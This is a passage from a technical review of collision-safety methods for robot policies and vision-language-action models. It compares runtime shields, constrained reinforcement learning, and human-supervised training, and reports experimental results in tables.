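Training the filter also requires labels showing which states break the rule. Tabbara and colleagues based these on exact distances from the simulator, which are not available in a real kitchen. They also tested whether vision-language models could label states from images instead. The most accurate of the 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. The comparison included GPT-5.5 but no model from the GPT-6 generation, which may do better. With labels like these, more than four in ten violations would be marked safe in the filter's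 training data, and the filter could learn to approve the actions that lead to them.

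## What a shield's corrections do to an imitation policy

A shield can prevent every collision and still leave the robot unable to finish its task. In the corridor, the policy keeps commanding the stopped robot to continue, and the braking shield keeps rejecting the command until someone moves the crate. A shield that could also steer would get the robot moving again, but might turn it to face a wall, a camera view that appears in none of the demonstrations.

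### How avoiding a collision can end in failure

A barrier-function shield corrects an action without checking whether the policy can continue the task from the state that follows. Suppose an arm is reaching for a sponge, and the shield pushes the gripper 10 cm sideways to avoid a bottle. The wrist camera now shows the sponge from an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next action is likely to be worse and may trigger another correction, which takes the arm even further from the demonstrated states. The errors compound as in behaviour cloning, but here the shield causes the first deviation.

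In *LAGO Policy*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed such a failure on a real arm pouring from a teapot. Their shield checked only for collisions and moved colliding actions to the nearest collision-free positions. An upward correction to avoid an obstacle caused the arm to jerk and the gripper to open unexpectedly, and the teapot tipped over.

A shield can make a policy succeed safely more often even when it lowers the overall success rate. *RAIL* (2024) tested a shield on a simulated arm that had to pick up a can among clutter. The arm's diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, succeeded in 78% of trials alone and 68% with the shield. But its safe success rate rose from 58% to 68%, because without the shield it had often succeeded by pushing the clutter aside. Trials took nearly twice as long with the shield. With a second policy, the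 shield lowered the safe success rate from 62% to 58%.

In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests on SafeLIBERO, task success rose from 49.1% without a shield to 55.5% with their full-body shield and 68.1% with AEGIS, because the shields prevented some collisions that would have ended the trial. On tasks that varied the target object, however, the full-body shield lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some trials failed because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the shield blocked it from touching.

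### Braking along the planned path

A shield can avoid pushing the robot into unfamiliar positions by changing only its speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, developed such a path-consistent filter, called PACS, for diffusion policies and similar VLAs. It works in four steps:

1. The policy outputs a chunk of changes in joint angles, and the software adds them up to get a series of waypoints.
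2. The software computes the fastest trajectory through these waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. Up to 1,000 times per second, it joins the next short piece of this trajectory to a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, and all the space a nearby person or object could reach in the same time.
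4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm executes the next piece. Otherwise, it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

PACS is therefore a predictive shield whose fallback stays on the planned path. Its safety proof assumes known limits on how fast people and objects move, on measurement errors and on how far the arm strays from its commands.

For tasks that require contact with a person, PACS allows the spaces to overlap if the robot's kinetic energy is below an injury limit. The limit is 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand that the robot could trap and 0.001 for a fork near the eye. For a moving mass of 2 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.51, 0.12 and 0.03 m/s.

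Braking must not put the policy in an unfamiliar situation either. On the real robot, Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policies camera images and joint angles but no speeds. An arm stopped partway along its path then produces much the same input as one moving through that position in a demonstration.

The first tests of PACS used three simulated tasks with a ball moving across the table. The policy succeeded in 70% of trials on average with the trajectory planner on but the braking off, and in 69% with braking that ruled out any contact. With a barrier-function shield, it succeeded in 4%. Planning a separate trajectory for each action, instead of one for the whole chunk, reduced success with PACS to 41%.

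The real arm had three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Each row of the table covers 30 trials per setting.

| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Safe success without PACS | Safe success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
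| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 0% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 0% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 0% | 63% |

A violation occurred whenever the calculation showed that a contact above the limit was possible, for example because the arm was moving too fast near a hand. The zeros therefore do not mean that the robot hit someone in every trial.

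On the sorting task, the researchers also tried a barrier-function shield, which had a success rate of only 43%. They plotted the gripper's path in several trials over the region that the demonstrations covered. The barrier-function shield often pushed the gripper out of this region, and the policy had trouble recovering, while PACS kept the gripper inside. The policy and the task were the same in both cases, so this comparison is good evidence that the direction of a correction matters.

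*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the same idea to simulated driving: it leaves the steering unchanged and corrects only the speed. In 68 scenarios where the driving policy always crashed without a shield, this reduced the collision rate to 10%, compared with 79% for a shield that could also steer. In one example, the steering shield made the car swerve into the oncoming lane.

PC-Diffuser's advantage came partly from correcting the plan repeatedly while the policy was still generating it. With a single correction at the end, the collision rate was 17%. Ku and Lyu's proof that a safe speed always exists assumes that a stationary car keeps its distance from others, which is false if another car is driving towards it.

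### When the path itself is blocked

Braking works in the sorting task because the person's hand eventually moves away. If a stationary crate blocks the path instead, a robot that can only slow down along its planned path will wait forever, so it stays safe but has a safe success rate of zero. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave replanning around stationary ones to future work.

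To get past the crate, the robot has to leave its path and then find its way back. Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, added a route to a shield like AEGIS. If the VLA's action chunk leads into an obstacle, the software compares a route on the left with one on the right. Each has a point where it begins to pass the obstacle, a point where it has passed it and a point where it rejoins the original path. The shield then minimises

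‖u − u_policy‖² + λ‖u − u_route‖²,

where u_route points towards the next of these points and λ sets how strongly the route counts. The second term applies only to the gripper's movement, not its rotation. The barrier condition still has to hold.

On SafeLIBERO, the route raised the safe success rate from 47.2% to 49.7%. With 320 trials per method, this is a difference of eight trials, which could easily be due to chance. On one of the four task sets, the rate fell from 73.8% to 67.5%.

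Shi and colleagues take control away from the policy for longer. Their policy learns from the demonstrations to predict a goal position for the gripper, such as the place where it begins to handle an object. If an obstacle is in the way, a planner moves the gripper around it to this goal, so the policy resumes in a familiar state. In tests on a real robot with unfamiliar obstacles, the robot succeeded in 18 of 20 trials with this planner, 10 with the shield that made only local corrections and 5 with no avoidance. The planner treats the gripper as a sphere and does not protect the rest of the arm.

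Another way to keep the robot in familiar states is to choose among the policy's own proposals. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) sampled 16 action chunks from a VLA whenever its first choice was unsafe, ran each in an exact copy of the simulation and executed the one with the fewest violations. If every chunk was unsafe, the method also tried lifting the gripper. Across several policies and benchmarks, the share of trials without a violation rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, and task success fell by at most 5 points.

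However, the policy often had no safe proposal. On one set of tasks, all 64 samples were unsafe at 43% of the decisions where π0.5's first choice was unsafe. The method also depends on very accurate positions. On the same tasks, a median position error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the safety gain.

### Demonstrating several ways to do the task

A policy that has learned only one way to reach an object is unlikely to cope when a shield forces it to take another. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the demonstrations to teach the policy several ways to complete each task. Their method, InteR-VLA, leaves collision avoidance to the shield.

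They tested it with two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, on a real Franka arm. The tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. In every trial, an obstacle stood on the direct path to the goal. As in AEGIS, an object detector located the obstacle for the shield.

For each task, the researchers recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations and then added 150 more of one of three kinds:

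- **Ordinary demonstrations** followed the direct path. Obstacles were present but not in the way.
- **Varied paths** curved or passed to the left or right, with no obstacle blocking the direct path.
- **Detours** went over, to the left of or to the right of an obstacle that blocked the direct path.

The table shows the results for familiar obstacles, with 20 trials per condition. The first column of results shows completed tasks, although the robot collided in all of those trials. The other columns show the safe success rate.

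| Task and VLA | Ordinary, no shield (all with collisions) | Ordinary, with shield | Varied paths, with shield | Detours, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With the shield, the robot never collided, but π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations completed each task only once in 20 trials, less often than without the shield. Training on the varied paths recovered most of the lost success, even though no demonstration showed the robot avoiding an obstacle.

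The type of demonstration seems to matter more than the number. With 50 extra demonstrations for the sponge task instead of 150, π0.5's safe success rate was still 50% with varied paths and 60% with detours. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the rate rose with the number of different detours. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 detours from the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of closing the drawer reached 65% on the drawer, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations alone.

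Huang and colleagues also changed the obstacles' size, type and location. With the shield, both kinds of varied training outperformed training on ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points in every setting. They also tested π0.5 in two harder settings, one with two obstacles on the path and one with an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped obstacle. Varied training gave safe success rates of at least 55% in these tests, compared with 0% and 5% for ordinary training.

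Varied training did not make the shield unnecessary. On the sponge task without a shield, π0.5 avoided collisions as follows.

| Training | Familiar obstacles | Unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Varied paths | 80% | 50% |
| Detours | 65% | 35% |

The policy trained without blocking obstacles did better, but with 20 trials per figure, the difference could be chance. A policy that has learned several paths may also sometimes take one that misses the obstacle.

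### Why varied demonstrations help

Huang and colleagues explain their results by how well the demonstrations cover the states that the shield produces. Let p₀ describe how often each state appears in ordinary demonstrations, p_v how often it appears in varied ones, and p_s how often the robot visits it with the shield on. They measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance

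TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds,

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. They prove that if p_v is closer to p_s than p₀ is, then any mixture of ordinary and varied demonstrations is also closer to p_s than ordinary demonstrations alone.

Suppose a gripper can pass through the centre, the left or the right of a workspace. Ordinary demonstrations always use the centre. With the shield on, the gripper uses the centre 40% of the time and the left 60%, so the distance between the ordinary and shielded distributions is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Varied demonstrations use each route equally often. A mixture of 50 ordinary and 150 varied demonstrations then uses the centre half the time and each side a quarter of the time. Its distance from the shielded distribution is 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.7.

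The theorem assumes that the varied demonstrations are closer to the shielded states, but Huang and colleagues did not measure whether this was true. Total variation also measures only overlap, so two sets of paths that never overlap get the same value whether they are 1 cm or 1 m apart. A neural network may work well at 1 cm and badly at 1 m. The theorem also treats the states the policy visits under the shield as fixed, but retraining the policy changes them. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect better results but does not guarantee task success.

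A more direct approach is to collect demonstrations in the states that the shield produces. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) did this by running DAgger on a physical vehicle with the shield on, so the expert's labels covered the states that followed a correction. The shield intervened repeatedly in the first episode but hardly at all by the fifth. InteR-VLA avoids DAgger's repeated rounds of driving, labelling and retraining. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) instead disturbs the expert during the demonstrations, pushing it towards dangerous states so that the policy can learn to recover.

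The evidence for InteR-VLA is limited because each condition had only 20 trials. The jump from 5% to 65% is too large to be chance, but 65% and 75% differ by only two trials. The absence of collisions in these trials also does not prove that collisions are rare.

All the tests used stationary obstacles that the detector could find and that left enough room to pass. The demonstrations varied the gripper's path, which is what a collision shield changes. A shield that limited force or kept a cup upright would change the robot's motion in other ways, and the demonstrations would have to vary in those ways. When the detector misses an obstacle, the policy collides as often as it would without a shield, which for π0.5 with unfamiliar obstacles was in at least half of the trials.

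## Putting safety into the reward or the training objective

If a shield misses an obstacle, the robot is only as safe as its policy, so it also helps to have a policy that seldom proposes dangerous actions. Behaviour cloning cannot optimise for this because its training objective has no term for collisions. In reinforcement learning, the robot practises a task and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Engineers can therefore train the policy to avoid unsafe events by subtracting from the reward each time one occurs.

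### Choosing a price for collisions

The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each unsafe event. The policy then maximises

expected task reward − λ × expected number of unsafe events.

A policy can score higher by sometimes incurring the penalty than by always avoiding it. Suppose the crate in the corridor is narrower and leaves room to pass. The robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 0.1 points per second. At full speed, a trip takes 20 seconds and the robot hits the crate on 2% of trips. At a lower speed, a trip takes 25 seconds and the robot hits the crate on 0.5% of trips. It can also refuse the trip and earn nothing.

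| Penalty per collision | Average score at full speed | Average score when slowing down | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.80 | 7.45 | Full speed |
| 100 | 6.00 | 7.00 | Slow down |
| 2,000 | −32.00 | −2.50 | Refuse the trip |

Slowing down is the best choice only if the penalty is between about 33 and 1,500. To calculate this range, the designer would have to know the collision rates before training.

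The useful range of penalty weights can be much narrower. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but incurred very large safety penalties. With a weight of 5, it kept its penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

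### Setting a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer limit the number of unsafe events directly. Its mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward r, a safety cost c and a budget d. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all time steps t, J_C is the expected sum of γᵗcₜ, and γ is a discount factor. A designer can also define several costs, each with its own budget.

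Many algorithms solve this problem by adjusting the price of violations automatically. The price λ is then called a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of practice, the algorithm improves the policy for the objective J_R − λJ_C and updates the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the corridor robot has a budget of 0.01 collisions per trip, α is 100, there is no discounting, and each update finds the best policy for the current λ. At first λ is 0 and the robot drives at full speed. It exceeds the budget by 0.01, so λ rises by 1 per update. After 34 updates, slowing down becomes the better choice. This puts the robot 0.005 under budget, so λ falls by 0.5 per update, and after two updates full speed is better again. From then on, the robot drives at full speed after one update in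 three.

If training stops at the wrong moment, the finished policy always drives at full speed and collides twice as often as the budget allows. Achiam and colleagues point out that this method guarantees a policy within budget only after training converges.

The optimal policy here drives at full speed on a third of its trips, which uses up the whole budget. Constrained training aims for the most rewarding policy within the budget, which may not be the safest one available.

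### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, tries to keep every policy during training close to the budget. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Use these trials to estimate how the expected reward and cost would change if the policy chose its actions with different probabilities.
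3. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within budget. Consider only policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most δ. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.
4. If no policy in this neighbourhood meets the budget, take a step that only reduces the cost.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the estimates in step 2 have the right value and slope at the current policy. They can be wrong further away, so step 3 limits the distance.

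Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε. If a step can cost at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.07.

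CPO did better in experiments than this bound suggests. On simulated robots, it kept the cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. In one test, a four-legged robot trained with a multiplier roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose sharply. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented violations on simpler robots but could greatly reduce their reward. However, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that this does not always work well.

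### What a small budget still allows

A fleet of robots that performs 1,000 trials a day can have ten collisions every day and still meet a budget of 0.01 collisions per trial. To allow the fleet only one collision a year, the budget would have to be about 0.0000027 per trial.

Training can hardly enforce such a small budget. A policy that met it exactly would collide about once in every 365 batches of 1,000 practice trials, so the algorithm would have almost no collisions to learn from. To verify the rate at 95% confidence, the team would need about 1.1 million trials without a collision.

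The constraint also depends on how the cost function scores different events. If touching a cardboard box and hitting a person both have a cost of 1, the budget allows either. Separate budgets would prevent the policy from trading one for the other, but the budget for hitting a person would be far too small for this method to enforce.

### Practising in a simulator

Demonstrations alone are not enough for this kind of training because they record what the expert saw and did, but not which events would have been unsafe. A team also needs a reward, a cost signal and somewhere the policy can make mistakes without harming anyone.

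Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, used a simulator for all three. They began with SPOC, a VLA trained by imitation, and had it practise in a collection of 150,000 simulated homes. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one from another room. The researchers also included five kinds of hazard:

- narrow corners where a robot can get stuck
- obstacles that it has seen but that are now out of view
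- fragile objects close to the target
- unstable objects, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

The simulator assigned a cost of 1 to each step with a violation. For violations that develop over several steps, such as knocking something over indirectly, it assigned the cost of 1 at the last step. A Lagrange multiplier balanced the total cost against the task reward.

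The table gives the success rate and the average safety cost per trial.

| Training | Finding an object | Picking up an object | Fetching an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Task reward only | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| Task reward with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
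| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

When trained on task reward alone, the fetching robot had three times the safety cost it had when trained by imitation. SafeVLA reduced the total safety cost across the three tasks by 84% compared with reward-only training, without reducing success. In a separate comparison, it also did better than every fixed penalty that met the same cost limit.

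The remaining costs are still high. A fetching robot averaged about eight steps with a violation per trial. Zhang and colleagues set each budget at 20% of the cost reached by training on reward alone, or about 2.3 per trial for finding an object. These budgets define safety relative to a policy that ignores it and are not based on how much damage people would accept.

SafeVLA stood out most on tasks that were impossible to complete, where its average cost was 2.2, compared with 14.6 for imitation and 71.7 for reward-only training. The reward-only policy kept colliding with things while making no progress, whereas SafeVLA's policy often searched for a while and then largely stopped moving. The researchers also ran a SafeVLA policy on a real two-armed robot but reported no collision rate for it.

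### Practising in generated video

Building a simulator for every kitchen or warehouse is expensive. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during practice with a world model that generates video of what would happen next. One round of practice has five steps:

1. The policy proposes 16 action sequences for the same instruction and starting image.
2. The world model generates the resulting video for each sequence, eight control steps at a time.
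3. One network estimates from each generated frame whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability that the robot touches an obstacle at each step.
4. The reward of a sequence is its average success score, and its cost is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
5. The algorithm compares each sequence with the other 15, and makes those with a better balance of reward and cost more likely. A multiplier η sets the weight of the cost and rises when the average cost exceeds 0.2.

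The world model and the contact network still had to learn what collisions look like. For each of four sets of tasks, they trained on 1,500 simulated runs, half of which contained a collision.

*SafeDojo* reports tests on SafeLIBERO. With obstacles near the target, its method raised the safe success rate from 39.0%, for a VLA trained on collision-free demonstrations, to 53.3%. SafeVLA's method reached 45.0%. Collisions fell from 36% to 27% of trials, so much of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. When the obstacles were farther along the path, an arrangement absent from training, the safe success rate was 49.6% for SafeDojo's method and 49.5% for SafeVLA's.

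On real Franka arms, the new method completed 35 of 50 trials safely, compared with 18 for SafeVLA's method and 5 for the demonstration-trained VLA, though each task had only ten trials. The team adapted the system to these arms with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so no real robot had to collide with anything for training, a substantial advantage over practising on hardware.

In simulation, the finished policy stayed within its cost budget but still collided in more than a quarter of trials. Its average predicted cost was 0.10, half the limit of 0.2. The budget applied to contact probabilities that a network predicted in generated video. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting this budget does not establish that the deployed robot meets the original constraint.

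The multiplier did not remove the need for tuning either. On one task, the safe success rate was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a poor starting value.

### Learning whether the robot can still stay safe

A sum of costs does not distinguish a robot that is about to crash from one that is in no danger, because neither has had a collision yet. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a feasibility value instead:

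V(s) = max over policies of min over time of γᵗℓ(sₜ).

Here ℓ is a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. As in latent safety filters, a negative V means a violation is unavoidable.

Those filters override actions at runtime, but ShieldVLA uses the value only during training. If the value of the policy's action is above a small threshold, the algorithm updates the policy using the task reward alone. Otherwise it ignores the reward and updates the policy to raise the action's value. The algorithm therefore applies no safety penalty when the robot is in open space, where one would make the policy needlessly cautious.

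The margin ℓ comes from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores each practice image on a list of questions. For a wheeled robot, the questions are how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether the two are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden and how much room there is to manoeuvre. The software computes a weighted sum of the scores, using fixed weights, and calibrates it with labels that mark only whether each practice run contained anything unsafe.

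Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA in five simulated settings. They counted a trial as successful only if it had no violation, so the percentages below are safe success rates.

| Setting | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified car | 22%, cost 2.7 | 32%, cost 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot | 34%, cost 14.6 | 54%, cost 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 59%, cost 1.8 | 68%, cost 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 34%, cost 9.0 | 49%, cost 5.5 |
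| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34%, cost 13.4 | 45%, cost 3.5 |

SafeVLA reported success rates of 86.5% for finding an object and 63.7% for fetching one, but these included trials with safety violations. Counting only successes without violations, the rates were 59% and 34%.

Part of ShieldVLA's advantage comes from how it uses the feasibility value. When Tayal and Nambi used this value as an ordinary penalty for the wheeled robot instead, safe success fell from 54% to 33% and the cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. The evidence for the vision-language scores is more mixed. Replacing them with a simple collision signal lowered the wheeled robot's safe success to 31%, but also lowered its cost to 2.8. In the fetching task, the collision signal raised safe success from 49% to 60%, but also raised the cost.

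The learned value can be wrong, so V ≥ 0 does not guarantee that the real robot is safe. Tayal and Nambi note that the method has to explore states close to danger during training, which is difficult where unsafe events are very rare. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

### Safer driving without advance warning

ShieldVLA's image scores are useful only if they change before a violation. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested whether a simpler kind of score changes in advance and found no such warning. The study scored simulated driving with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a description. One set of descriptions covered good driving and another covered danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier.

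During training, scores for matching good driving added a bonus to the reward, and scores for matching danger raised the Lagrange multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming called an episode a catastrophe if its safety cost exceeded four times the budget.

| MetaDrive setting | Catastrophes with ordinary constrained training | Catastrophes with image scores |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic, small map | 14.0% | 32.7% |
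| Medium traffic and map | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Heavy traffic, large map | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The improvement in heavy traffic is probably real, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 3 to 22 percentage points. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because repeating the training with the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by about 8 points. Some of the cars may simply have driven less. With image scores, 29% of episodes in heavy traffic had no safety cost but almost no reward, compared with 5% without the scores. In light traffic, the scores appear to have made driving more dangerous, though that test had only three training runs per method.

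Tetteh and Fleming looked for advance warning of collisions by examining the steps before them in a separate racing simulator. On average, all the scores, including the one for danger, were lower before contact than at other times. They did not repeat this check in MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

Even a perfect danger detector could not have provided a warning through the multiplier, because the algorithm averaged the danger scores over each batch of 20,000 steps, which erased their timing. The average also tightened a budget of 25 by only about 0.001. The gain in heavy traffic must therefore have some other cause, perhaps the bonus for good driving.

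The racing test also shows that a low safety cost can be misleading. In 1,000 episodes, no car completed even the first stage of the track. Across training methods, average safety cost and distance driven had a correlation of 0.98, so the cars with the lowest costs were mainly the ones that moved least.

### Training for safety without a reward

A team can also make a policy safer without any reward or cost by changing what the expert demonstrates. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, push the robot towards danger while the expert is controlling it, so that the demonstrations include recoveries. At each step, the robot executes

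π*(x) + d(x),

where π*(x) is the expert's action in state x and d(x) is the push. The dataset records only π*(x). If the software pushes a robot towards a wall and the expert steers away, the policy therefore learns to steer away.

The software uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the direction that reduces the robot's safety value fastest. It then pushes the robot in that direction, with a limit on the push drawn at random for each step. Ciftci and colleagues also tried random noise instead of the directed push, but this did not make the policies safer.

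They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that had to steer around obstacles. When the maximum push rose from 20% to 60% of the robot's steering range, the trained policy's collision rate fell from 19% to 7%. The safe trips scored about 6% worse on the expert's own measure, because more of the demonstrations showed recoveries and fewer showed efficient driving.

In a hardware test of SAFE-GIL, a person demonstrated flying a small drone between obstacles. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations collided in 11 of 20 trials, and the one trained on demonstrations with pushes collided in none, though 20 trials are too few to show that collisions are rare. The researchers also added a shield to the ordinary policy, using the same simplified model of the drone that they had used to choose the pushes. The drone still collided in two of five trials in one obstacle layout, because the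 model ignored the delay between a command and the drone's response. The same error did less harm in SAFE-GIL, which used the model only to choose instructive pushes.

SAFE-GIL still needs a model of the robot and a definition of failure while the expert is demonstrating. If the pushes are too strong, the expert may fail to recover. A team also could not safely push a robot towards a real person to collect demonstrations, so it would have to use a dummy or a simulator.

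### When a trained limit is reliable

Training against a cost can make violations rarer on average, under three conditions.

**The cost has to measure the actual hazard.** *SafeDojo*'s collision labels record whether the robot touched an obstacle but not how hard, so its training treats a light brush and a violent impact the same. A cost for collisions also doesn't penalize a robot for failing to keep a cup upright.

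**Training has to cover the conditions of use.** When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA in single rooms without the five staged hazards, its cost for finding an object was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Changing colours, lighting or materials raised the fully trained policy's cost to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget of 2.3. ShieldVLA was less sensitive to appearance in the household tests, but its wheeled robot's cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 when colours and lighting changed together.

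Putting safety into the reward or the training objective is enough by itself only when occasional violations are tolerable, as when a robot sometimes bumps into a sofa. Hu and colleagues call safety learned this way a soft objective, since nothing enforces it at runtime. A robot that could crush a hand therefore needs additional protection.

Where these conditions hold, a trained limit has the advantage of adding no components to the finished robot. ShieldVLA, for example, does not use its scoring model after training. Avoiding collisions may also make the policy faster, since they can knock the target away or block the arm. In *SafeDojo*'s tests with obstacles near the target, the average trial took 269 steps, compared with 288 for the policy trained only on demonstrations.

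A policy that proposes fewer unsafe actions needs fewer corrections from a shield. In a simulation by Ciftci and colleagues, an aircraft had to follow a runway using camera images. A shield with access to the aircraft's true position kept an ordinary imitation policy on the runway, but the policy could not steer back to the centre line. The policy trained with SAFE-GIL corrected its course much earlier and returned to the centre.

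## Experiments that compare or combine the methods

A shield or human supervisor protects a robot only while it is in place, whereas training should make the policy itself safer. A fair comparison therefore needs to count violations separately while the shield or supervisor is active and after researchers remove it. Most such comparisons use reinforcement learning in simulation, so they apply to an imitation-learned policy mainly if engineers continue to train it.

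### A human supervisor against a safety cost

In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person supervise a policy as it learned to drive in the MetaDrive simulator. The person sat at a steering wheel and took over when a dangerous situation was about to arise.

Their method, HACO, receives no task reward and no collision signal. During takeovers, it learns a value Q that is higher for the person's action than for the policy's, and it passes these values back to earlier states. Training then maximises

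Q + entropy of the policy's actions − expected future takeover cost.

The entropy term encourages the policy to try different actions where the person allows it. The takeover cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the policy's action and the person's, and it applies only at the first step of each takeover.

Li and colleagues compared HACO with constrained learners and with learners that received a fixed penalty for each collision. The comparison learners used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as well as CPO. The study counted a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle as a violation. All the tests were run without a human, on new roads.

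| Method | Training steps | Violations in training | Violations per 1,000 training steps | Violations per test trial | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC, Lagrange multiplier | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
| CPO | 1 million | 4,360 | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
| PPO, Lagrange multiplier | 1 million | 11,640 | 11.6 | 1.18 | 51% |
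| PPO, fixed penalty | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 3.41 | 69% |

HACO had about 61 times fewer training violations than the best constrained learner, mostly because it trained for a thirty-third as many steps. Its violation rate per step was only 1.8 times lower. The total number of violations still matters if every violation damages a real car. HACO needed only about 50 minutes of supervision, with the person in control for 28% of the steps.

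Without the human, HACO lost its advantage in safety. It averaged 0.79 violations per trial and the constrained learner averaged 0.72, a difference too small to distinguish them given how much the results varied between training runs. SAC with a fixed penalty did about as well. The human driver averaged 0.16, so HACO's policy collided about five times as often.

HG-DAgger also had few violations in training (38), but its policy averaged 2.38 violations per test trial and reached its destination in only 4% of trials. A low count during training may simply mean that the supervisor was good at preventing accidents.

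The policy can also pick up the supervisor's habits. Li and colleagues report that their cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, because people usually rescued a car by slowing it down.

### The same comparison with an automatic expert

EGPO's risk bound is too weak to guarantee much, but EGPO did better in experiments. Peng and colleagues trained each method for about 200,000 steps in MetaDrive, then tested the policies without the expert.

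| Method | Test success | Violations per test trial |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Conservative Q-learning, from recorded driving | 72% | 0.24 |
| SAC, fixed penalty | 68% | 8.68 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| SAC, Lagrange multiplier | 65% | 2.21 |
| GAIL, another imitation method | 60% | 0.68 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |
| PPO, Lagrange multiplier | 43% | 1.03 |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 41% | 3.93 |
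| CPO | 21% | 1.71 |
| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |

EGPO almost matched the expert's success rate with fewer than half as many violations. Behaviour cloning had the fewest violations, but its cars averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO, and reached the destination less often.

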